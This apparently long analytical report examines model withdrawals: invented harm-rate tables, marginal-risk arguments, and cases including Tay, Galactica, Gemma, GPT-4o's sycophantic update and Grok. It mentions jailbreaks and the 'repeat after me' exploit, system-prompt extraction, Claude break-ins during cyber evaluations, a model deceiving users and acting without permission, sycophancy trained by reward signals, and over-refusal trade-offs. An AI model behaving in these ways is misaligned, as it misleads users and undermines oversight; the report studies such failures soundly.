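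The table changes one assumption at a time. All figures are invented, and the three middle columns give serious harms in the first week.

| Changed assumption | Fix while running | Permanent removal | Suspend until fixed | Days until fixing in place overtakes removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 15 | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| Running model causes 20 harms a week | 9.7 | 15 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| No harms continue on substitutes | 19.4 | 0 | 2.3 | Never |
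| 35 a week continue on substitutes | 19.4 | 35 | 17.3 | 3.5 |
| Substitutes cause 50 a week | 19.4 | 50 | 23.7 | Ahead from the start |
| Fix takes 1 day | 9.1 | 15 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Fix takes 6 days | 34.9 | 15 | 13.4 | 19.6 |
| Fix prevents 50% of harms | 28.6 | 15 | 17.9 | Never |

Suspending a faulty model during the fix is better than keeping it available if the substitutes cause fewer harms than the model does, and worse if they cause more. Restoring the model is better than leaving it off only if the repaired version causes fewer harms than the substitutes. In the original case, the fix must therefore prevent more than 62.5% of the harms. Engineers who expect a fix to prevent 90% may find that it prevents only 50%, so the developer should test it before restoring the model, even if that adds a day to the suspension.

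Anthropic's criteria cover only part of this calculation. Breadth, ease and discoverability affect how many harms the model causes while it is running, and capability gain roughly corresponds to the share of those harms that would stop if the model were withdrawn. The criteria include the time needed for a fix only as a reason to raise the level, and they omit the model's value to its other users.

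### The dispute over marginal risk

In the example, removal prevents 25 of the 40 weekly harms because the other 15 continue elsewhere. If 38 continued, removal would prevent only two, and everyone who used the chatbot safely would still lose it. This is the argument for judging a model by its marginal risk. Withdrawing a model for a fault its competitors share does a lot of damage for almost no benefit. Anthropic made a version of this argument about Fable 5 after finding that weaker models could reproduce what the jailbreak had obtained.

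Competitors' safeguards differ widely, so whether they share a fault has to be tested. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. More recent models differ too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026.

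These differences can count for or against removal. Withdrawing a well-protected model may push its users towards a worse one, as in the row of the table where substitutes cause 50 harms a week. Withdrawing the least protected model would make attackers work harder, even though rival models could in principle do the same things. The effect also depends on who is causing the harm, since an attacker will look for the weakest model, but somebody asking about medicine will probably open whichever chatbot is familiar.

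The main objection to reasoning from marginal risk is that if every company does it, nobody ever withdraws a model. Suppose five companies offer equally dangerous models, and every attacker who loses access to one moves to another. Withdrawing four of the models would prevent no attacks, but withdrawing all five would prevent every attack. Each company can truthfully say that acting alone would achieve nothing.

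The argument also counts against much milder measures. Suppose the 40 harms a week came from attackers instead of wrong doses, and the fix was a filter that blocked 90% of them. Four harms a week would get past the filter, and if 15 in 40 of the blocked attackers succeeded elsewhere, they would cause another 13.5. The total of 17.5 would be worse than the 15 under removal. If every blocked attacker succeeded elsewhere, the filter would prevent no harm. Few people conclude that developers should stop filtering, so it is odd to treat the same argument as decisive against withdrawal.

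A further problem is that the baseline changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that could find Log4Shell before anyone else would have scored high, but a model that finds it today scores zero because every scanner detects it. The lower score is sensible in this case, since defenders can now find and repair the flaw. But the score would also fall if five other companies released models that could find such flaws, even though the world would have become more dangerous. The scale does not distinguish between these two reasons for a low capability gain.

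*Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a programme that rewards researchers for finding flaws in AI models, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10, with up to four points depending on how many companies and models the technique affects. A weakness shared by many models therefore scores higher, whereas an assessor using Anthropic's scale might count the other vulnerable models as evidence that the technique adds little. 0DIN's approach suits somebody deciding which weakness the whole industry should repair first, while Anthropic's suits one company deciding what to do about its own model.

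The industry has not settled what to compare a model with. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from common practice. A reasonable compromise would be to count only what nobody can take back, such as public tools and open-weight models, because these limit what a withdrawal can achieve. A competitor's hosted model would not count, because its developer could withdraw it too. In an emergency, however, a developer has to take hosted substitutes into account, since its users will switch to them. It should then warn the other developers and the authorities, and not close the case because other models share the fault. *Deployment Corrections* similarly expects outside bodies to get involved after a severe incident that could recur in other companies' models.

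### Costs to legitimate users, and mistakes in timing

Removing a model also takes it away from people who use it to prevent harm. Security teams use the same abilities as attackers to find flaws in their own software. Willison (2026), who writes a blog on software and AI, relayed the argument that the Fable 5 prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that blocking them would make the model worse at fixing bugs. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 did have a drawback of this kind, since it flagged harmless coding requests more often.

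Safeguards can become more precise with time. Anthropic reported in September that Fable 5.1 blocked fewer requests by mistake than Fable 5 had at launch. But there is still a trade-off between helping legitimate users and refusing malicious requests. In Anthropic's tests without the extra safeguards it adds for customers, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model evaluated, but also refused malicious requests least often. Limiting access to vetted users would let some defenders keep getting help with legitimate work. Anthropic says it expects to block work such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) until it can limit that access to people it knows to be legitimate.

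Suspending the invented chatbot for three days prevents about 11 serious harms but also takes it away from legitimate users. If ten million people use it every day, they lose 30 million days of use in total, or about 2.8 million for each harm prevented. Most of those lost days are a minor nuisance, but a few may matter a great deal, for instance if the chatbot would have told somebody to go to hospital.

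The developer must also decide before it knows whether the report is correct. If it is, leaving the model running causes about 3.6 serious harms a day (25 ÷ 7) that suspending it would prevent. Suppose a day without the chatbot does as much total damage as one serious harm. Suspending is then worthwhile if the report has more than about a 28% chance of being correct (1 ÷ 3.6). If a day's outage does only a tenth as much damage, a 3% chance is enough. If it does more damage than 3.6 serious harms, the developer should restrict the model instead of suspending it, even when it is sure of the fault.

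Companies are likely to wait too long before suspending a model. A mistaken suspension brings complaints and lost revenue within hours, while the harms from a late one may be scattered among people who never learn what caused them. Officials may act too soon, since the public will blame them for a disaster they failed to prevent, and the company bears most of the cost of an unnecessary order.

Some delays happen because nobody has found the fault. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed three break-ins by Claude, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a fourth, from January, which the company found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

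Weekly averages are a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose a fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of helping somebody kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is 10 deaths a day, more than the 5.7 serious harms a day from the chatbot with the wrong doses. Yet there is a 97% chance that a month will pass without incident, so a developer that waited for evidence of harm would usually seem to have been right. A developer facing such a fault should suspend the model first and investigate afterwards, because it can reverse a mistaken suspension within days.

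## Taking down a public demo: Tay, Galactica and Gemma

A developer has much less to weigh when withdrawing a public demo, a free page or account where anyone can try the model. Microsoft shut down Tay in 2016, Meta shut down the demo of its science model Galactica in 2022, and Google removed Gemma, a family of small open-weight models, from one of its websites in 2025. Each company acted within hours or days of complaints that made the news, which concerned racist abuse, invented science and a false accusation against a US senator, respectively.

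### Tay

Microsoft put Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. The chatbot's posts imitated a young woman's, and Microsoft expected them to improve as more people talked to it. A similar Microsoft chatbot, XiaoIce, already had some 40 million users in China, and the company wanted to know whether such a chatbot would work in a very different culture. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that the developers had added a lot of filtering, run user studies and stress-tested the chatbot. Some of the filtering worked. For example, Tay gave a harmless prepared answer to questions about Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014.

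Users soon found that Tay would post whatever they typed after "repeat after me". Many of the most offensive posts were dictated this way, but not all. When somebody asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered, "It was made up". Microsoft began deleting posts, but Tay published more than 96,000 in about 16 hours, roughly 100 a minute, which was too many for people to check. Microsoft then suspended the account. According to BBC's *Tay*, the company at first described the suspension as a chance to make "adjustments".

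Microsoft first blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay’s commenting skills", in an email quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Lee apologised the next day, blaming a coordinated attack on a vulnerability he did not name and calling the failure to prepare for it a "critical oversight". This explanation fits the dictated posts better than it fits the answer about the Holocaust. It also leaves out Microsoft's decision to let strangers' messages shape what the chatbot wrote, on a site where many people would enjoy abusing that.

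Lee said Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent. On March 30, staff accidentally put the chatbot back on Twitter while testing it. Tay posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took it offline again and made the account private. The first shutdown had evidently left a tester able to reconnect the chatbot to its public account, so a developer that withdraws a model should also revoke the passwords and keys that let it reach the public. Microsoft never officially relaunched Tay, and released a different chatbot, Zo, that December.

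### Galactica's three days online

Meta's AI research division built Galactica to help scientists who could no longer keep up with the literature (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, *Galactica*, 2022). Search engines find papers but do not organise the knowledge in them, and the team thought a language model could do so by writing reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes on request. They trained it on 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from some 48 million scientific papers and most of the rest from computer code, reference works and scientific databases. On a test of recalling equations, Galactica scored 68.2%, against 49.0% for the latest GPT-3 at the time. The team also used it to help write their paper's abstract and conclusion.

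Meta opened a public demo of Galactica on November 15, 2022. VentureBeat (2023) quotes the company's promise that the model could "summarize academic literature, solve math problems, generate Wiki articles" and more. In the Galactica paper, Taylor and colleagues advised against using the model for general knowledge and admitted that its suggested citations favoured popular papers. They also called a way of verifying a model's answers "critical for production applications", but had not built one. On TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions on health, law and other subjects, the largest version chose the right answer 26% of the time, compared with 21% for an earlier Meta model.

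The team also reported that Galactica was "significantly less biased and toxic than existing language models". For the toxicity test, they gave the model 5,000 short openings, had it write the next 20 tokens of each several times, and rated the results with a classifier. This measures how readily a model drifts into abuse. Visitors to the demo instead typed in the subject of a whole article, on any premise they liked, and Galactica wrote it.

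Testers soon published Galactica's output, including encyclopedia entries on the history of bears in space and the benefits of being white, and a research paper on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Galactica also invented papers and attributed some to real scientists. Many people found this funny, and Al-Sibai's *Facebook Takes Down AI That Churns Out Fake Academic Papers* quotes the verdict "hilariously bad". Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, was more worried by the answers that looked normal. He asked about subjects he knew and found every answer wrong or biased but authoritative in tone, which he called dangerous.

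Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington who studies misinformation, objected mainly to how Meta had presented the model. In press coverage that World Culture Pictorial reposted, he compared the demo to a game in which the player starts a sentence and autocomplete finishes it, whereas Meta had offered it as a source of facts.

On November 17, the team thanked people for trying the demo and announced that it had "paused the demo for now". The models stayed available to researchers. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) presumed that Meta planned to release an improved version, but the demo never returned.

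Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, defended Galactica and blamed its critics. "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" he wrote. His complaint was fair for the more absurd examples, since someone who asks for the benefits of eating glass is usually trying to make the model fail, but it does not apply to Black, who had asked ordinary questions.

Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, was more self-critical a year later, in an account that Willison (2023) reproduced. He wrote that his team of eight, about a tenth the size of others building such models, was overstretched and released a "demo of a base model without checks". A base model is trained to continue text, with little or no further training in which requests to refuse, so it continues from a racist title as it would from any other. The team relied on visitors' good faith and on four warnings about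 hallucinations (false information stated confidently). It also wanted to learn what scientists would ask, because their questions would have been useful in later training. Taylor complained that journalists had tested the model outside its field, but conceded that the team should have known better.

### Whether the Galactica demo was dangerous

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and well-known teacher, took a position between the two camps. He supported the researchers and thought their work technically impressive, but he saw a risk of large-scale fakery and wished Meta had assessed the demo more thoroughly before releasing it. He also pointed out that nobody had a robust way to weigh the model's benefits against its harms, which helps explain why experts disagreed so sharply about the same outputs.

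Most of the outputs that caused the outcry probably did little direct harm. The tester who asked for a history of bears in space knew that it was false, and so did almost everyone who saw it on Twitter. Someone who wanted to flood websites or journals with fake papers could have done real damage, but taking down a web page hardly hindered them, because the weights remained in circulation and GPT-3, which could also write plausible nonsense, was already on sale. *An Evaluation on Large Language Model Outputs* (2023) describes researchers running one of the larger versions the following year.

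Galactica's demo could mislead honest visitors. A student who asked for a summary of the research on a disease, for example, could have copied down an invented reference that looked like any other, and Meta had told visitors to expect summaries of the literature. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, later told VentureBeat that the company removed the demo to make sure that people "were not misled into using it". She said Meta had never meant Galactica as a product and had misjudged what the public would expect of it.

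Meta's decision protected those visitors for about two weeks, until OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. ChatGPT had the same fault and attracted an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months. OpenAI described the problem prominently in its announcement, but students could still get fluent summaries with invented references, now from a far more popular tool. Pineau maintained that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. If she was right, some people who would have used Galactica turned to a less reliable model.

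In hindsight, the pause prevented little. Meta could not have known that on November 17, and because nobody relied on the demo, stopping it was reasonable. The demo was unreliable and badly presented, and it was dangerous chiefly to visitors who believed the publicity. A fifth warning on the page would hardly have helped. Admitting only researchers who applied would have removed most of the danger to the general public, and Meta did this with its next language model, Llama, in February 2023. When somebody asked why researchers had to fill in a form, LeCun replied that Galactica's critics had "told us this was going to destroy the fabric of society".

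### Gemma

Google offers Gemma mainly to software developers, who can download the weights or use the models through Google's API. Until the end of October 2025, people could also try Gemma in AI Studio, a website for building AI applications, where they only had to declare that they were developers.

At a Senate committee hearing on October 29, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked Google's Markham Erickson about Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who was suing Google over false claims its models had made about him. Erickson replied that hallucinations were a known problem and that Google was working hard to reduce them. The next day Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about false claims Gemma had made about her. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, Gemma described an accusation by a state trooper during a 1987 campaign for the state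 senate and linked to news articles. Her campaign was in 1998, the trooper did not exist, and the links led to error pages or unrelated stories. She demanded an explanation by November 6 and told Google to shut the model down "until you can control it".

Google removed Gemma from AI Studio late on Friday, October 31, hours after Blackburn published the letter. Many accounts date the removal to November because the press covered it the following Monday. Google did not address the specifics of her complaint, according to a TechCrunch report in *ICYMI in TechCrunch* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025). The company wrote that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, that it had never intended the model for consumers, and that developers could still use it through the API.

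Her letter doesn't specify how often Gemma made such accusations, or with what settings. According to an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint* (2025), the question was leading, and AI Studio has controls that can make a model more likely to produce falsehoods. Blackburn also saw a pattern of bias against conservatives. Testing that would require asking the same question many times about politicians of both parties.

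In a second letter, Blackburn (2025) reported that Google called hallucinations unavoidable and considered the removal from AI Studio sufficient. She objected that developers had already built hundreds of applications on copies of the weights. Google could not have recalled those copies even if it had agreed to shut Gemma down. Her better argument was that Gemini, Google's main model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question, so the fault was not inherent in the technology. The likely reason for the difference, according to TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model* (2025), is that Gemma lacked the search tools and accuracy incentives that Google had built into Gemini. A small model that runs offline cannot easily have search tools.

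Removing Gemma from AI Studio did deal with the narrower problem Google described. Anyone could reach the model there by ticking a box, and TechRadar argues that most people treat a model they can talk to as a public chatbot, whatever its developer calls it. After the removal, members of the public could no longer ask Gemma about a politician on a Google page.

Starbuck's account makes that decision look less prompt. He says he told Google in December 2023 that Bard, its chatbot at the time, was spreading falsehoods about him, and that Google's models were still inventing crimes in October 2025, after two letters to its lawyers. Google told the court that he had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate, Reuters reported (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit*). In July 2026 the Delaware judge refused to dismiss the suit,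 without deciding whether Starbuck's allegations were true (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

If the allegations are correct, Google failed to adequately address Starbuck's complaints for almost two years but acted on Senator Blackburn's in about a day. Blackburn's office has more influence, but her complaint was also cheaper to act on. Starbuck was complaining about Google's AI products in general, including Gemini, which the company could not switch off without a large commercial loss. Removing Gemma from AI Studio cost it very little.

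Under US law, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Google argued that Starbuck had not alleged enough to show this, but the judge let the claim proceed. If courts eventually hold that repeated complaints give a developer that knowledge, developers will have a strong legal reason to restrict a model soon after somebody reports that it made a false accusation.

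Google soon brought the Gemma family back to AI Studio. 9to5Google (2026) reported on April 2 that users could try the two largest versions of Gemma 4 there. Google's *Gemma 4* announcement says the family has been downloaded more than 400 million times. It promises rigorous security checks but mentions no new protection against false claims about real people.

### Why demos are the easiest models to withdraw

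Withdrawing a demo takes almost none of the preparation that withdrawing a commercial model does. Microsoft only had to suspend one Twitter account, and Meta only had to close one web page. Neither company had paying customers to notify or move to a fallback model. A demo's faults usually do less harm than a product's because it has fewer users, but the disruption from withdrawing it shrinks much more because hardly anyone depends on it.

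Gemma was less clearly a demo than Tay or Galactica, because developers used AI Studio for their work. Google kept the API open, so developers whose software already used the model could continue using it. But VentureBeat reported that Google did not clarify whether it had saved existing Gemma projects in AI Studio. The publication advised businesses to keep their own copies of work that relies on experimental models.

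Companies also publish demos largely to make a good impression, so once a demo attracts mainly ridicule, its owner has a reason to remove it even if the fault is minor. Microsoft, Meta and Google could therefore act without working out how often the fault occurred, how much harm it did or where users would go instead. Lee's condition for Tay's return was too vague to test, and Meta and Google set none. That was tolerable for a chatbot built for entertainment, but if a developer treated a widely used model the same way, whether millions of people kept their service would depend on how prominent the complainant was.

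A team that can easily withdraw a demo may also be tempted to test it less before launch. By the time Microsoft took down Tay and Meta took down Galactica, screenshots of the worst outputs had spread well beyond the models' users. Using the "repeat after me" trick on Tay or asking Galactica for an article on a ridiculous subject took no skill, so a few hundred invited testers who were allowed to misuse the models would probably have found both faults within a day.

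## Rolling back a faulty update: GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025, an update caused GPT-4o to flatter its users. OpenAI withdrew only that version and restored an earlier one, so people could keep using ChatGPT throughout. About 500 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time, and GPT-4o was the default model, so OpenAI could not close the service the way Meta had closed its Galactica demo.

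### What the update did

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek people's approval at the expense of accuracy or usefulness. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in the people who rate its answers instead of giving better answers. Flattery is the most obvious symptom, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model also did worse, validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

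Some of the results were comic, as when ChatGPT told a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a more serious test, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. Complaints started at once. The company watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27 it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's instructions as a stopgap. It began the rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours, so the faulty version was in use for roughly four to five days.

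### The training changes OpenAI blamed

OpenAI turns a base model into a chatbot in two main steps. It trains the model on examples of ideal answers, then applies reinforcement learning. In the second step, the model writes several answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

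In its first explanation of the April update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, called that explanation "paper thin". OpenAI gave a fuller one on May 2. The update had combined several changes, including a new signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

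An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. If user approval has 0.4 times the weight of the main signal, the candid answer wins by 0.90 to 0.76. The flattering answer wins once that weight passes 0.75. Two changes that each add 0.2 to the weight would both pass when tested alone, because each would raise it only to 0.6. Together they would raise it to 0.8 and train the model to flatter.

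OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

### What the tests and testers had shown

Before launch, OpenAI ran the update through fixed sets of test questions, had experienced staff talk to it, checked its safety, and gave it to a small share of users to compare with the existing version (an A/B test). The update generally did well on the test questions, and users in the A/B test liked it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although avoiding it was part of the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

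OpenAI and The New York Times give somewhat different accounts of what the staff testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that some found the model's behaviour "slightly off" but that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports a more specific warning. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the version, known internally as HH, too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became part of the formal review, but in that case OpenAI's process failed to pass on a warning from its own specialists.

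OpenAI then had to choose between its testers' impressions and its measurements. It released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test was poor evidence on this question because it measured whether people liked the answers, which is what the new training signal had rewarded. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users of HH were also more likely to return each day, which the product team counted in its favour. A flattering chatbot would probably do well on both measures.

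### The stopgap and the rollback

ChatGPT sends the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, along with each conversation. OpenAI can edit this text without retraining the model, which let it act on Sunday night. Willison (2025) published a comparison of the old and new prompts, which a well-known jailbreaker had obtained. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

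OpenAI confirmed that the phrase about the user's vibe in the old system prompt had not caused the fault, although an employee had said at first that the system message had produced unintended effects. Other observers reported that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer.

As that mistaken lead shows, the main advantage of a rollback is that the developer doesn't need to know the cause of the fault. OpenAI was still working out what had gone wrong after it restored the earlier version. Repairing the update would have required a correct diagnosis, more training and another round of tests, and the company had just learned that its tests could miss the fault.

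Changing the system prompt is also a weak remedy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), a safety report, says that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's answers less than further training does. The change was still a sensible way to reduce harm during the day or two that a rollback takes.

### What a rollback requires

To roll back an update, the developer must have kept the earlier version in a form that it can quickly put back into service. Besides the weights, it needs the system prompt, the filters and the settings for each tool, because these also affect the behaviour users see. A developer that overwrites them at every update may be able to restore the old model but not the old product. OpenAI still had GPT-4o's previous version, released in late March and known internally as GG.

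The surrounding software must also work with the older version. The earlier model may not handle a new memory system or tool-calling format introduced with the update, and customers may have rewritten their instructions to suit the newer model. OpenAI said it spread the rollback over about 24 hours to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults, even though the version it was restoring had been in use only days before. Restoring that version after three months would presumably have been harder.

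The developer also needs good reason to think that the earlier version is safer overall. If an update fixes a dangerous jailbreak but makes the model more flattering, rolling it back removes the added flattery but makes the jailbreak work again, and attackers may have learned about it in the meantime. The developer would have to add the fix to the old version or block the jailbreak with a classifier.

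OpenAI had no established launch test for sycophancy, so it could not readily measure how much better GG was, and there were signs that GG was also sycophantic, though less so. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion* describes a stark difference in flattery between GPT-4o and o3, another OpenAI model, even before the April update.

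Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI chose not to go back further because GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people therefore returned to a version that OpenAI's chief executive had apparently included in his criticism. OpenAI adjusted the system prompt of the model that stayed in service. But when it eventually measured sycophancy, the most recent GPT-4o still scored 0.145, nearly three times its successor's score.

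### What the rollback could not undo

The rollback changed only later answers, so it did nothing for anyone who had already quit a job or stopped taking medicine with the faulty version's encouragement. OpenAI would also have had trouble finding such people, because at the time its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and it did not search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

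A later estimate gives a rough idea of how many vulnerable people might have used the update. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The same share of April's 500 million weekly users would be about 350,000 people, though the share may have been different then. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their condition, but flattery that merely annoys most people could be dangerous to them.

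The rollback also did not fix faults that both versions shared. In March, Altman and other executives began receiving emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. They report that such harm continued through the spring and summer, long after OpenAI withdrew HH. One of the dead, the Californian teenager Adam Raine, took his own life on April 11, two weeks before OpenAI released the update.

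The quick reversal may have made the larger problem easier to overlook. OpenAI announced that it had removed the sycophantic update and that people were again using a version with "more balanced behavior". That version was more balanced than the withdrawn update, but the announcement could easily have reassured readers about a model that still had a serious fault. GPT-4o stayed available in ChatGPT until February 2026, when OpenAI removed it while defending lawsuits over users' suicides.

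### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations, and sometimes to try updates on volunteers first.

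OpenAI introduced the sycophancy test with GPT-5. It reported a score of 0.052 for the default version and 0.145 for GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5 during training for low scores on a measure of sycophancy. If the tests used a similar measure, they may overstate the improvement, because the model could have learned to avoid what the measure detects without losing the underlying tendency.

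OpenAI took longer to add tests for related harms. In May, it said that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows that in August the company still released a version of its default model without testing for emotional reliance or for how the model responded to users showing signs of delusion or mania. When OpenAI later ran the mental health test on that version, only 27.3% of the answers complied with its policies. The October 3 update raised that figure to 92.6%, and raised compliance on the emotional reliance test from 50.7% to 97.6%. OpenAI had chosen the test conversations because its models handled them badly, so the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary users got a harmful answer. But they show that a model can pass a test for flattery and still respond badly to people in a crisis.

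Commercial pressure soon returned. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Daily return was one of the measures on which HH had done well.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model deceived users and acted without permission. This is the best evidence that the company now lets behaviour block a launch. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) credited the company for not shipping "a faulty product". Deception had been on OpenAI's list of launch-blocking problems since May 2025, so the decision fits its promise. But it was probably an easier decision than the one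 about HH. A model that "regressed" has presumably done worse on some measurement, whereas in April 2025 the measurements looked good and only the testers objected.

OpenAI has also become more open about small updates. It released HH without notes on its limitations. For a ChatGPT update in August 2026, it published *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, a report with mental health tests and, for the first time, separate tests of how the model treats teenagers.

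Sycophancy has not gone away. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article from October 2026, says OpenAI is still working to make ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) placed GPT 5.4 in the middle of a group of recent models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, while Grok 4.20 Reasoning, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus had moderate to high sycophancy scores. Models tended to side with users more in personal conflicts than in work conflicts. Other language models did the scoring very consistently, but they may all miss the same problems.

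### xAI's repair of Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, faced a more conspicuous fault in July 2025. Its chatbot Grok, which replies to people's posts on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company traced this to a software update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update accidentally brought old instructions back into use and changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. xAI's apology, reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), said that the old code made Grok susceptible to extremist posts, and that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model".

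If so, restoring an earlier model would not have helped. Instead, xAI paused Grok's replies after the update had been live for 16 hours, removed the old code, reworked the system around it and published the new system prompt. It also deleted offensive posts and said it had taken steps to stop Grok from posting hate speech.

Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) pointed to another possible cause, an instruction added the previous weekend that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. xAI removed that instruction on July 8. Because it also removed the old code, outsiders cannot tell which did more to cause the posts, or whether the model itself was more easily led than xAI admitted.

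xAI stopped the replies before making its repair, whereas OpenAI kept ChatGPT running on the faulty version with a changed prompt until the rollback was complete. A pause was much cheaper for xAI because few people depended on Grok's replies on X. The fault was also easier to see. Grok posted in public, so anyone could report the worst replies within minutes, while ChatGPT's most harmful answers appeared in private conversations with people who may have welcomed them.

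xAI could not remove every trace of the episode either. A week later, Willison (2025) relayed the company's explanation of a fault in Grok 4, its newest model. When users asked for its surname, Grok 4 had none to give, so it searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. xAI had to change its prompts again.

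## Suspending and restoring a model in wide use: Claude Fable 5

Unlike OpenAI and xAI with their faulty updates, Anthropic could not decide for itself when to withdraw Claude Fable 5 or when the repair was good enough. In June 2026, three days after launching Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it withdrew both from everyone because the Commerce Department's order covered foreign nationals and Anthropic could not apply it to them alone. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after several federal agencies had approved a repair.

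### One model with two sets of safeguards

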